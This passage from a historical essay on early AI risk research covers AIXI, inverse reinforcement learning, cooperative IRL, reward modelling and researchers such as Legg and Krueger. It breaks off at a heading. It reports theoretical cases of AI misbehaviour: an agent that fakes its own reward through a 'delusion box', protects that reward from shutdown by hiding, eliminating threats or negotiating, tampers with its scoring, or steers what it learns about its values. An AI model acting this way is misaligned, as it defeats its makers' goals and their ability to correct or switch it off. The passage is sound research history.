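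The agent then observes data that had a probability of 0.1 under the 10-bit hypothesis and 0.8 under the 12-bit one. Multiplying the 4-to-1 odds by these likelihoods gives 0.4 to 0.8, so the posterior probabilities are one third and two thirds. Action A is now worth 10/3, or about 3.33, and B is worth 6 × 2/3 = 4, so the agent picks B.

Looking two cycles ahead shows why the formula alternates between max and Σ. Whichever action the agent takes first, it learns from the payment which hypothesis is true. It can then choose correctly in the next cycle, where it expects 10 × 1/3 + 6 × 2/3, or about 7.33. The expected total is therefore 11.33 if it starts with B and 10.67 if it starts with A. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance would do best to choose B twice, for an expected total of 8.

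### What the theory guarantees

Hutter wrote that there were strong arguments for AIXI being "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", but he could prove only weaker claims. Legg repeats an example of Hutter's in which an agent must choose between two unmarked doors. One leads to plentiful reward forever and the other to none, and the agent cannot go back. No agent can be sure of choosing well in both this world and the one with the doors swapped, and AIXI can only guess.

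Hutter's main positive result is that if a single agent can eventually do as well as possible in every environment of some class, then the version of AIXI for that class will too. Legg showed that many standard classes meet this condition, roughly those where no mistake is permanent. But the result doesn't bound how long this takes. With 1,024 buttons, only one of which gives a reward, about 10 bits are enough to specify the right one, yet any agent without prior knowledge makes around 500 wrong presses on average before finding it. The number of mistakes can thus grow like 2^K, where K is the number of bits needed to specify the environment, whereas Solomonoff's bound for pure prediction grows only in proportion to K.

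The choice of universal computer also matters, because it determines which programs are short. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for single-agent reinforcement learning, but cites 2015 work by Jan Leike and Hutter showing that a badly chosen prior can keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour. Risk researchers who treated AIXI as a model of superintelligence were therefore using an agent somewhat less capable than its reputation suggested.

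### The delusion box

The Singularity Institute took an early interest in this theory. Legg reported in 2008 that the institute listed one of Hutter's papers among its core readings, and that Nick Hay, a doctoral student with links to the institute, was examining whether AIXI could help study the safety of intelligent machines. According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

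Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau worked out a more formal version in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their agent is much like AIXI, but has a device called a delusion box between the world and its senses. Every action has two parts. One goes out to the world, and the other is a small program that the box applies to each incoming observation before the agent receives it. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

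A reward-maximizing agent has a clear incentive to use the box, because its reward is part of what it observes. It can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step, whatever is happening outside. Ring and Orseau calculated how confident the agent must be that the box exists before it is certain to do this. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box.

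- Using the box is worth at least P × 1, because it pays 1 if the box exists and, at worst, nothing if it doesn't.
- Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes perfect reward in every world without a box.

The first amount exceeds the second once P is greater than 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box is there. One that expects 0.9 may wait until it is about 91% sure. These thresholds are upper limits, so the agent may well switch earlier. Doing well at the intended task delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, unless the honest reward is perfect.

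Ring and Orseau then changed what the agent was trying to maximize. A goal-seeking agent, which scores once its observations show that it has reached a goal, also uses the box if faking those observations is quicker than reaching the goal. An agent that scores by predicting its observations correctly uses the box to make them predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which scores by ruling out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, has a reason to leave the box alone, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it made up itself.

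In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau make the agent mortal by letting the environment read and rewrite its program. They consider a simple case in which the only possible change is to replace the agent with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to report zero. The original agent has already set the box to report 1, so it receives full reward for exactly as long as its code stays intact. The best policy for a reward maximizer is therefore identical to the best policy for an agent whose only goal is survival. The box only needs to falsify the reward, so the agent can still receive true information about threats.

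An agent that only enjoys false rewards is useless but fairly harmless. One that guards them is more worrying for safety, because it might act against anybody able to switch it off. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways for a goal-seeking agent to make itself safe enough to use the delusion box.

They called their results "statements" and backed them with "arguments". The equivalence with survival covers only a special case, and only an agent that already knows its environment. They expected learning agents to behave similarly in the limit but did not prove it. Their closing suggestion, that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for general AI, is harder to accept. It follows if an agent is judged only by whether it does what its utility function was supposed to make it do, but this agent's utility function gives no weight to people.

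In 2015, MIRI used a simpler version of the same reasoning, in which a box presents pictures and questions and scores the answers. A brute-force learner in the style of AIXI would become very good at answering if the box were unbreakable. Otherwise, the highest-scoring plan is probably to open the box and alter the scoring, because the learner never examines its hypotheses to see where a score comes from.

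### Dewey's value learners

In 2011, Daniel Dewey, who later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that an agent that maximizes reward will pursue the reward signal instead of what its makers wanted, so they should give it something else to maximize. He first replaced reward with a utility function U, which assigns a value to a whole history h of actions and observations. Because U can take the actions into account, it can give a low value to a history in which the agent faked its observations.

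Nobody knows how to write down a U that captures human values, however. Dewey therefore proposed an agent that is uncertain about U and learns about it from experience. Such a value learner rates a possible future h at

Σ P(U | h) · U(h), summed over all candidate utility functions U,

where P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given everything that happens in h. The agent's makers must supply the candidates and a rule for what counts as evidence about them, which is still a tall order.

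In *Learning What to Value*, a Usenet thread that Tyler (2011) started about a draft of Dewey's paper, Curt Welch objected that this did not escape the original problem. Any real machine must calculate its values in hardware, he argued, and a sufficiently intelligent agent could tamper with that hardware just as it could with a reward signal. Tim Tyler replied that it makes some difference whether the calculation belongs to the agent or to its environment, though perhaps not much. Welch's objection seems too quick. An agent that judges plans by its present utility function has no reason to tamper with the hardware, since the resulting future would be bad by its present standards. But this holds only if the machine judges plans that way, which the formula can't guarantee.

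In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute found a different weakness, which is that a value learner that acts while it is still learning may have a motive to influence what it learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent thinks two utility functions are equally likely, an easy one on which it could score 10 and a hard one on which it could score 2. If it asks its makers which one they meant, it can expect to score 6 on average. If its rule for evidence lets it ensure that the answer always favours the easy one, it can expect to score 10. Armstrong worked out when this happens for some types of agent, and described an "indifferent" agent that gains nothing by steering its own learning.

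The Singularity Institute used the two 2011 papers, one by Dewey and one by Ring and Orseau, to narrow its subject. About a year later, its paper *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cited both and set aside "today's reinforcement learning agents" because such an agent might hijack its own reward. It added that these agents may be unable to become superintelligent because they don't model themselves. This was partly a choice of topic, since the paper was about the goals of future machines. Still, it applied a result about an agent with unlimited computation to the small programs that researchers were running in 2012, a year before DeepMind's Atari network.

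### Five assumptions

Whether results of this kind carry over to neural networks depends on what the models take for granted.

| What AIXI has | What a trained network has |
|---|---|
| An explicit class of hypotheses, containing every computable environment | A set of functions that its architecture can express, of which training keeps one at a time |
| An explicit prior, 2^(−ℓ(q)) | A tendency towards some functions, which comes from the architecture, the starting weights and gradient descent |
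| A planner that consults predicted reward before every action | Weights that training has adjusted, with or without any prediction of reward |
| Unlimited computation | A limited amount of arithmetic for each output |
| A place outside its environment | A computer somewhere in the world, though its training set-up usually ignores this |

The assumption that the agent plans matters most in the delusion box argument. Ring and Orseau's agent uses the box because it predicts that doing so will increase its reward, even if it has never tried it. A network trained by reinforcement needn't make any such prediction, because in some common methods the reward only changes the weights after the network has acted. Other systems are closer to AIXI. DeepMind's Atari network estimated the future reward from each joystick movement, although it did not simulate what would happen next, and a program like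 AlphaGo does search through possible futures. The argument therefore applies much better to some trained systems than to others, and knowing that a system learned from reward is not enough to tell how well it applies.

Welch had made roughly this point in 2011, in an exchange with Tyler in which neither offered experiments. Welch wrote that no practical AI would simulate the future before every move, and that real learners repeat what has worked in similar circumstances. Tyler answered that he expected intelligent machines to work more or less by predicting the consequences of possible actions, as he thought the brain did.

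The lack of an explicit prior and list of hypotheses also makes it harder to predict what a neural network will learn. In principle, one can calculate what AIXI will believe after some evidence by updating its prior. A network's architecture and training favour some functions over others, but researchers have to discover which ones, mostly by experiment.

Some LessWrong readers thought that unlimited computation was a bad starting point even for theory. Commenting on MIRI's post about its approach, Jacob Cannell suggested that assuming enormous computing power might make problems harder. Soares replied that an agent can always leave the extra power unused. Another commenter answered that the assumption could still lead researchers to study the wrong questions. AIXI has enough computing power to use a single, fully detailed model of the world, so theorists worry about what happens to its goals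 when that model changes. A limited machine would have to switch among several rough models, and would face the different problem of keeping its goals consistent across them.

AIXI and ordinary reinforcement learning both wrongly place the agent outside its environment, as a separate system that exchanges signals with the world. Ring and Orseau removed part of this assumption by exposing the agent's code to the environment, but they still assumed that an infinitely fast external machine executed it. Theorists recognized this problem before most practitioners, who had little reason to worry that a game-playing program would rewrite its own score.

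### Was this engagement with machine learning?

There is a fairly good case for describing AIXI as a reinforcement learner. It uses reinforcement learning's formalism of actions, observations and rewards. Legg derives the value of an agent's future from a version of the Bellman equation, the field's standard tool. The equation defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the value of whatever comes next. Legg's version keeps the entire history, whereas textbook algorithms usually assume that the current state is enough.

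Legg's thesis also contains some ordinary machine learning. One chapter derives a formula for the learning rate in a method that estimates future rewards from experience. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the estimates, and researchers normally tune it by hand. Legg tested the formula on several small problems, including a grid in which wind pushes the agent off course. It outperformed two standard algorithms, though only modestly in one comparison. The programs used no neural networks, and Legg left extending the method to larger problems for later.

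MIRI argued that it helps to solve a problem in principle before trying to solve it in practice. As evidence, it reported that DeepMind's founders had named the completion of Legg's thesis as one of four signs that the time was ripe for work on general AI. This account is second-hand, and Legg was himself one of the founders, so the endorsement was not fully independent. MIRI also acknowledged that DeepMind was not trying to implement AIXI, so although the thesis may have persuaded the founders that the goal made sense, it did not supply their method.

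Much of the case against the theory comes from its own supporters. Legg wrote in 2008 that AIXI had caught the imagination of people interested in artificial general intelligence but was "not widely known in academic circles". He added that attempts to turn such theories into practical methods had produced only much weaker versions of them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) called the results of later approximations promising, but *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) still said the approach "differs essentially from mainstream" research.

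Like Hutter's work, Legg's and Ring's may not count as the early AI risk community's own. All three did research at IDSIA, a Swiss institute where Jürgen Schmidhuber's group was training neural networks. That puts AIXI's theorists physically close to deep learning research, but it also means the community borrowed most of its mathematics from outsiders. Dewey's and Armstrong's papers are better examples of its own contribution. Welch complained that Dewey's draft described reinforcement learning machines without using the term or citing the field's work. The published version discussed reinforcement learning by name, so the omission may only show that the draft was unfinished.

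In the same 2015 discussion of MIRI's approach, Cannell compared the attention AIXI received on LessWrong with the attention it received in machine learning. He found a great many mentions of AIXI on LessWrong and one on Reddit's machine learning forum. He put the citations of papers on AIXI at around 100, which he considered minor by the field's standards. These measures are crude, and a theorem about reinforcement learning is part of machine learning even if few people read it. But if Cannell's counts were even roughly right, someone who learned about machine learning from LessWrong in 2015 would have had a very misleading picture of what its researchers were doing.

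## Inverse reinforcement learning as a middle case

Dewey's value learner needed a rule from its makers for what counts as evidence about human values. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats people's behaviour as that evidence and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Unlike AIXI, IRL programs run on ordinary computers, and researchers can build them with or without neural networks. Work on IRL therefore brought the early AI risk community closer to deep learning practice than work on AIXI did.

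### How Ng and Russell set up the problem

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They suggested using the algorithms to teach machines by example and to work out what reward a natural system is maximizing.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward function, whereas IRL infers the reward function from behaviour. In the simplest version, the inputs are a finite list of states, a list of actions, the probabilities P_a of moving between states under each action a, a discount factor γ, and a policy, which specifies what the person does in each state. The output is a list R with one reward for each state.

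R must make the observed policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the exact condition, which is easiest to write if a₁ stands for whichever action the person takes in each state. For every other action a, and in every state,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix. Let V list the total discounted reward that the person will collect from each state by carrying on as before. By the Bellman equation, V = R + γP_a₁V. Solving this for V gives (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, which is the right-hand part of the condition, so the condition becomes P_a₁V ≥ P_aV. This means that the person's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action would lead to. Oh derives the same inequality in a set of lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

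Suppose a flat has two rooms, and its owner always goes to the kitchen and stays there, though she could go to the bedroom at any time. The condition then reduces to R(kitchen) ≥ R(bedroom). Kitchen and bedroom rewards of 10 and 0 satisfy it, as do 1 and 0.99, and −3 and −50.

Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy the inequality. If R is zero everywhere, V is too, so both sides are zero whatever the person does. An agent that cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another, so any behaviour is optimal for it.

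Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and dealt with it by adding rules for choosing among the rewards that fit. One rule favours rewards that make the observed action look much better than the next best, within some limit on their size. Another favours small rewards that are zero in most states. Linear programming can then find the best candidate efficiently, but that candidate may still be wrong. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the first rule assigns 1 to the kitchen and −1 to the bedroom, although nothing the owner did shows that she dislikes the bedroom. If the penalty on size is heavy enough, the zero reward is chosen again.

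They also covered the more realistic case in which the observer sees only some examples of the behaviour. The program guesses a reward function, finds the best policy for it, and compares that policy with the examples. It then adjusts the reward to favour the examples more clearly and repeats. Each guess requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, which later made the method hard to use on real robots.

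The ambiguity has not gone away. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, still describes IRL as "inherently ill-posed".

### Eight coffees out of ten

People don't always choose what they like best, so most IRL researchers allow for mistakes. In the standard model, a person picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(αu), where u is how much they value the option and α measures how reliably they choose what they value. An α of zero means choosing at random, and a very large α means almost never making a mistake. For a choice between coffee and tea, this gives

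P(coffee) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αd))

where d is how much more the person values coffee than tea.

Suppose someone picks coffee 8 times out of 10. The odds are 4 to 1, so the best estimate of αd is ln 4, or about 1.39. But the choices determine only the product, and many pairs of α and d give the same product.

| Explanation | d | α | αd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference for coffee, careless choices | 10 | 0.139 | 1.39 |
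| Moderate preference, moderate care | 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Weak preference, careful choices | 0.1 | 13.9 | 1.39 |
| Preference for tea, perverse choices | −1 | −1.39 | 1.39 |

Watching a thousand more choices would make the estimate of 1.39 more precise but would not separate α from d. Often this matters little, because an observer can still compare a person's preferences if α is the same for all of that person's choices. If the same person picks tea over water 16 times out of 17, the odds are 16 to 1. Since ln 16 is twice ln 4, this preference is twice as strong as the earlier one. The comparison fails if α varies. A person who chooses drinks absent-mindedly and houses with great care will seem to care less about drinks, relative to houses, than they really do.

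The last row is more serious, because a machine acting on it would bring the person tea. Researchers normally exclude it by requiring α to be positive, which assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer. This is sensible, but the ten drinks provide no evidence for it.

### Why more data and simpler theories don't help

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that the problem with the coffee drinker is quite general. They assumed the best case for the observer, including perfect knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every state. The observer must then split this behaviour into a reward function and a planner, their term for whatever turns a person's goals into actions, including any biases.

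Any pattern of behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the behaviour anyway. An AI that acts on its guess about the reward therefore has no guarantee of doing well. Whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring simple explanations doesn't help the observer reject such a contrived planner, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program, as the AIXI theorists measured it. Suppose someone always picks coffee. They might want nothing and pick coffee by reflex, they might find picking coffee rewarding in itself and always take the highest immediate reward, or they might find it unpleasant and always take the lowest. Each explanation needs only a description of the behaviour plus a few lines of code, so all three are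 about as short as an explanation can be. Putting a minus sign in front of both the true reward function and the true planner also gives an explanation that predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer than the true one.

A realistic account of a person is probably much longer. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for a box of chocolates, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argued informally that the realistic account is much longer, and called this a conjecture. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest.

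Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational, which cannot be learned from observation alone. People correctly guess each other's wishes every day, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The older ambiguity that Ng and Russell described is milder, because an observer can largely resolve it by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments.

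With strong enough assumptions, the problem becomes solvable in special cases. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts weigh one kind of mistake against the other. Under certain conditions, an observer can identify that trade-off exactly, even if the people decide suboptimally. In practice, researchers therefore have to choose which assumptions to build in. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to every observer, including a neural network, but proving it did not require studying one.

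### Inferring the preferences of biased people

Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman had started on that question two years earlier in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). They wanted to infer what people value when their mistakes follow a pattern. Their example was someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats mistakes as random noise may predict this person's smoking very well, but it will wrongly infer that they want to smoke.

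Their model allowed for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which people overvalue whatever is immediately available. If a reward delayed by d days is discounted by a factor of 1/(1 + d), $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100. When the same choice is 30 days away, the $100 is worth about 3.23 and the $110, a day later, about 3.44. The person now plans to wait for the $110, but will take the $100 when the day comes.

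Evans and colleagues put such agents on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice sets out for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop, and goes in. She is "naive" because she didn't foresee the temptation. Beth has similar tastes but is "sophisticated", so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The researchers wrote each kind of agent as a short probabilistic program. They then used a computer to work backwards from the agent's path, checking many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type of agent, and giving more weight to those that made the path likely. The results for Alice's walk implied that either her choices were very noisy or she was naive. If she was naive, she must have preferred the café to the doughnut shop, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

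They compared the program's conclusions with those of human volunteers in three experiments. In one, 120 people rated four explanations of Alice's or Beth's route, and the top-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth. In another, 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing the agent's tastes or what it knew. The program and the volunteers agreed on the top three kinds of explanation for each route, with false beliefs and plain preferences ranking above temptation.

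The last experiment showed an agent who chose the doughnut shop on two walks and the café on one. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 volunteers agreed. Evans and colleagues took this as support, but that is only 27 people, about what coin tosses would give. The result does show that many people don't infer preferences simply by counting choices.

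The experiments tested whether the program's reasoning resembled people's, not whether it correctly identified what someone truly wants. Evans and colleagues acknowledged this and listed a better standard of evaluation and more realistic settings as priorities for later work. The program also succeeded partly because its makers had specified which biases to look for.

This is clearly machine learning motivated at least in part by concern about AI. The paper acknowledges a 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute, apparently the one for Evans's work with Taylor that MIRI announced that summer. The paper appeared in December 2015, just before a cut-off at the end of that year. But the program searched exhaustively through a table of possible agents and contained no neural network.

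### A game between a person and a robot

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two faults in the plan of having a robot watch people and adopt their reward function. The first, which is easy to correct, is that the robot would want what the person wants for itself. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring the person coffee, not to want coffee. The second is that IRL assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching, and someone who simply makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is.

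"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models the interaction between a human and a robot as a two-player game in which both receive the human's reward. Only the human knows the reward function, but both players know the prior probability of each possible reward function and observe each other's actions. Because they share the reward, the human has an incentive to teach and the robot has an incentive to learn, so neither behavior has to be programmed in.

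In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she values staples slightly more, and acting alone she would make two of them, worth 1.02. A robot running ordinary IRL would infer that she prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is then 51, about 4 more than if she had made two staples.

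This illustrates one of the paper's main results, that a person who knows the robot is using IRL can sometimes do better by not behaving as IRL assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the players' best joint strategy can be found by solving a problem with a single decision-maker, which is much easier than solving most games of this type. The robot's beliefs about θ are all it needs to remember from the past. However, the proof assumes that the person and the robot can agree on a strategy in advance, which the researchers acknowledge may not be feasible with real people.

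The experiment used a simulated robot on a grid and a simulated human with 500 different reward functions. When the human went straight to the best spot and stayed there, as assumed in IRL, the robot fell short of the best possible reward by an average of 11.3. When the human toured the good spots in order to teach, the average shortfall was 0.2. In a harder version with ten features instead of three, the shortfalls were 16.1 and 4.3. The robot learned by a standard IRL method without a neural network. The paper appeared in June 2016, after a cut-off at the end of 2015.

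### IRL with neural networks

Robotics researchers were already combining IRL with neural networks. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, July 2015) described a method in which a network computes the reward for each place on a map. The method applies the noisy-choice idea from the coffee example to whole routes, so that a route's probability is proportional to e raised to its total reward.

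In each training step, the network assigns a reward to every square. The program calculates how often a traveller with those rewards would visit each square, and subtracts this from how often the demonstrator visited it. Backpropagation uses the difference as an error signal to adjust the network's weights, raising the reward of squares that the demonstrator visited more often than the program calculated.

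The tests were toy problems. In one, every square of a grid was red or blue, and a square was good if exactly four of the nine squares in its neighbourhood were blue and bad if exactly five were. The network learned this rule well, while the rival methods struggled. On an older benchmark, the network only matched the best rival and needed more demonstrations. Most of these experiments used a network with just two hidden layers, so they probably didn't require a large laboratory's computers.

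In *Guided Cost Learning* (March 2016), Finn, Levine and Abbeel applied the approach to a real robot. They guided its arm by hand through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task, and a small neural network learned a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. Their program improved the robot's behaviour and the cost function together, so it didn't have to solve a complete control problem for every guess at the cost function. With a hand-written cost function for putting a plate in a dish rack, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. With the learned cost function it succeeded every time, while an earlier IRL method always failed. At pouring almonds into a cup, their method succeeded 84.7% of the time and the earlier method 10%. A simpler cost function without a neural network never succeeded at pouring.

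Finn and colleagues also found that a learned cost function transferred poorly to new conditions, which the theory gave little reason to expect. Ng and Russell had called the reward function the most "transferable" description of a task. When Finn and colleagues trained the robot afresh on new cup positions, using the cost function already learned for pouring, it succeeded only 34% of the time. The 84.7% success rate came from continuing to learn the cost while practising in the new position. The cost function had captured what mattered near the demonstrations but little beyond them. Attempts to learn a cost directly from camera pixels failed because too many cost functions fitted the data.

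A practical version of IRL was available in 2015, and some of the people developing it were at Oxford, where Evans also worked. This makes it harder to argue that the community avoided neural networks because nobody yet knew how to use them for this problem. Evans didn't necessarily choose badly, since his question was how to allow for human biases, and a more flexible reward function would have made the ambiguity worse. Still, he could not have learned from his grid of restaurants how badly a learned reward might transfer, which Finn and colleagues did learn from their robot.

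Pieter Abbeel co-wrote both the robot paper and the cooperative IRL paper. A defender who counted him as an ally of the community because of the cooperative IRL paper could also claim the robot paper, which would be a real example of hands-on work if the cut-off were the end of 2016. But one such paper would still be consistent with "almost none", and the robot research had no stated connection with catastrophic risk.

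### From demonstrations to comparisons

Learning from demonstrations requires somebody who can demonstrate the task. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind instead showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward function from the answers, and a deep reinforcement learning agent tried to maximize it. With about 700 comparisons, the agent came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on several simulated robot tasks. Results on Atari games were more mixed, with about 5,500 comparisons per game. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward function, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

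This method is closely linked to IRL. The network's reward function r assigns a probability of e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))) to a person preferring clip A to clip B, which is the coffee-and-tea formula with α set to 1. Setting α to 1 fixes the scale of the rewards, and its positive sign rules out the perverse chooser. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the formula's assumption that people usually pick the clip they consider better is normative.

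In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned this into a general research plan. They proposed to separate learning what the user wants from learning how to achieve it. They stated that the plan assumes that machines can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. If so, users could train agents to do things that they couldn't do themselves, whereas training on demonstrations usually doesn't lead to performance far above the human level. They said that success was not guaranteed.

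Companies that train chatbots in 2025 and 2026 still use human feedback in much this way. People compare two answers to the same question, a network learns to predict which they will prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to score well. Like IRL, this method infers an unknown reward from human choices, normally with the same formula. It also has the same ambiguity. If people prefer flattering answers, their choices alone can't show whether they value flattery or are fooled by it, just as the smoker's cigarettes can't show whether the smoker wants to quit.

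In other ways the resemblance has weakened. The people giving feedback judge text rather than pursue their own goals in a world the program can model, so nothing corresponds to the transition probabilities in Ng and Russell's condition. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, use the comparisons to adjust the chatbot without training a separate reward model. Another AI system often makes the comparisons. Much of the training in mathematics and programming is ordinary reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, based for example on whether a program passes its tests.

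### Does the later success count?

The history only partly supports the argument that early IRL research was an early stage of the method now used to train chatbots, and so was effectively deep learning research. Leike and colleagues credit Dewey with the first formal treatment of the alignment problem and Hadfield-Menell's group with refining it, but for learning from comparisons they cite a separate line of reinforcement learning papers that began in 2012. The risk-motivated researchers seem to have contributed more to stating the problem than to developing the technique, and deep learning from comparisons might well have arrived without them.

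A more direct link between this early work and later neural reward models would not answer the stronger charge either, because that charge is about what the community did before the cut-off. In 2015 Evans and colleagues inferred tastes in restaurants by exhaustive search, without neural networks, and the later success of neural reward models doesn't change that. Moving the cut-off to the end of 2016 would bring in cooperative IRL, but that work didn't use neural networks either.

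The later history is better evidence against a different criticism, that research done without neural networks was bound to be useless once they became dominant. Leike and colleagues wrote that most of the challenges and approaches they discussed "do not inherently rely on deep neural networks". Legg, a coauthor of the plan, had written the thesis on AIXI, and Leike had studied AIXI's priors with Hutter. By 2018 both were working on deep reinforcement learning at DeepMind, and they could bring with them the problem of learning a reward function from people.

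## Who trained or studied neural networks before 2016

A perfect counterexample to the stronger charge would be a member of the early AI risk community who already worried about catastrophic AI and trained or studied deep networks before 2016 to make AI safer. Nobody discussed below clearly fits that description, but people who fit only part of it still matter because the charge as worded doesn't mention worry or a safety purpose.

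### David Krueger in Montreal

Krueger first heard about deep learning in 2009, as an undergraduate doing neuroscience research in Houston. A professor gave a five-minute talk on it and ended with the conventional wisdom that it didn't work. Hinton's online course changed Krueger's mind three years later. He had thought the kind of AI he knew from science fiction was at least a century away, and now thought it was more like a couple of decades. In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, then one of the world's leading centres for deep learning, where Yoshua Bengio was one of his supervisors.

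His research there was hands-on. In October 2014 he, Laurent Dinh and Bengio described a network that can run in both directions. It turns a picture into numbers that follow a simple probability distribution, and when run backwards it turns random numbers into a new picture. A year later he and Roland Memisevic published a method for stabilizing recurrent networks, which read text or sound one step at a time. Penalizing changes in the size of the network's internal state between steps improved its predictions of text and its recognition of speech sounds. Neither project was about catastrophic risk.

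An email that Krueger sent at the time, and has since published, is fairly good evidence that he was already worried. After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, Bengio sent his research group an article criticizing an open letter on AI from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists and called for a "radical refocusing" of research. The thread grew to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

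It is less clear that he belonged to the community. He knew that people "in some obscure corners of the internet" were making similar arguments, and he thought the arguments were pretty good, but he was never quite convinced that a superintelligent AI would necessarily want to take over the world. He seems to have been a sympathetic outsider who joined the community later.

Krueger says that, as far as he knows, he was the second person to enter AI largely because of the risk of human extinction. He thought he was the first until he learned that Owain Evans, who had supervised him as an intern, had done so a couple of years earlier. His impression would be hard to check, but if it is even roughly right, it supports the critics' case more than the defenders'. Evans's work on inferring preferences used no neural networks, so nobody would have gone into deep learning out of concern about extinction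 before 2013. The only other possible counterexamples would be people who were already in AI or had entered it for other reasons.

### Shane Legg and the Atari network

By 2015 Shane Legg had written his thesis on AIXI, co-founded DeepMind, and co-written, with 18 others, its paper in *Nature* on a neural network that played Atari games.

The researchers shrank each screen image to 84 by 84 grey pixels and gave the network the last four images, so that it could tell which way things were moving. Three layers detected visual patterns, a fourth combined them, and the output layer gave one number for each available joystick action. This number, Q(s, a), was the network's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. Training reduced the squared difference between Q(s, a) and

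r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward the network received, s′ is the next situation, the max is over the actions a′ available there, and γ was 0.99. The right-hand side is itself partly an estimate by the network, so the process can easily become unstable. The researchers made it more stable in two ways. They trained the network on random samples from its last million steps rather than on consecutive ones, and they computed the target with an older copy of the network, which they replaced only occasionally.

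In "Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" (2015), DeepMind researchers trained a separate network for each of 49 Atari games, using the same design and settings throughout. Each network trained on 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. To compare scores across games, the researchers set random play at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%. The networks reached at least 75% on 29 games and beat the best earlier learning programs on 43. They scored 1,327% on Breakout, where the player knocks down a wall with a ball, but 13% on Ms. Pac-Man and 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must take many correct actions before receiving any reward.

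Legg was also worried about AI well before this. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, he called it his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He therefore meets the criteria of date and concern more clearly than anyone else. However, the Atari research aimed to build a more general learner rather than a safer one. It is an exception to the stronger charge only if Legg counts as a member of the community.

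Like Legg, Joel Veness worked on both AIXI and Atari. He had led the work on the AIXI program that played Pac-Man, and he was also one of the Atari paper's 19 authors. Studying idealized learners evidently didn't stop people from moving to deep networks once they had a reason to.

### Dario Amodei and Chris Olah

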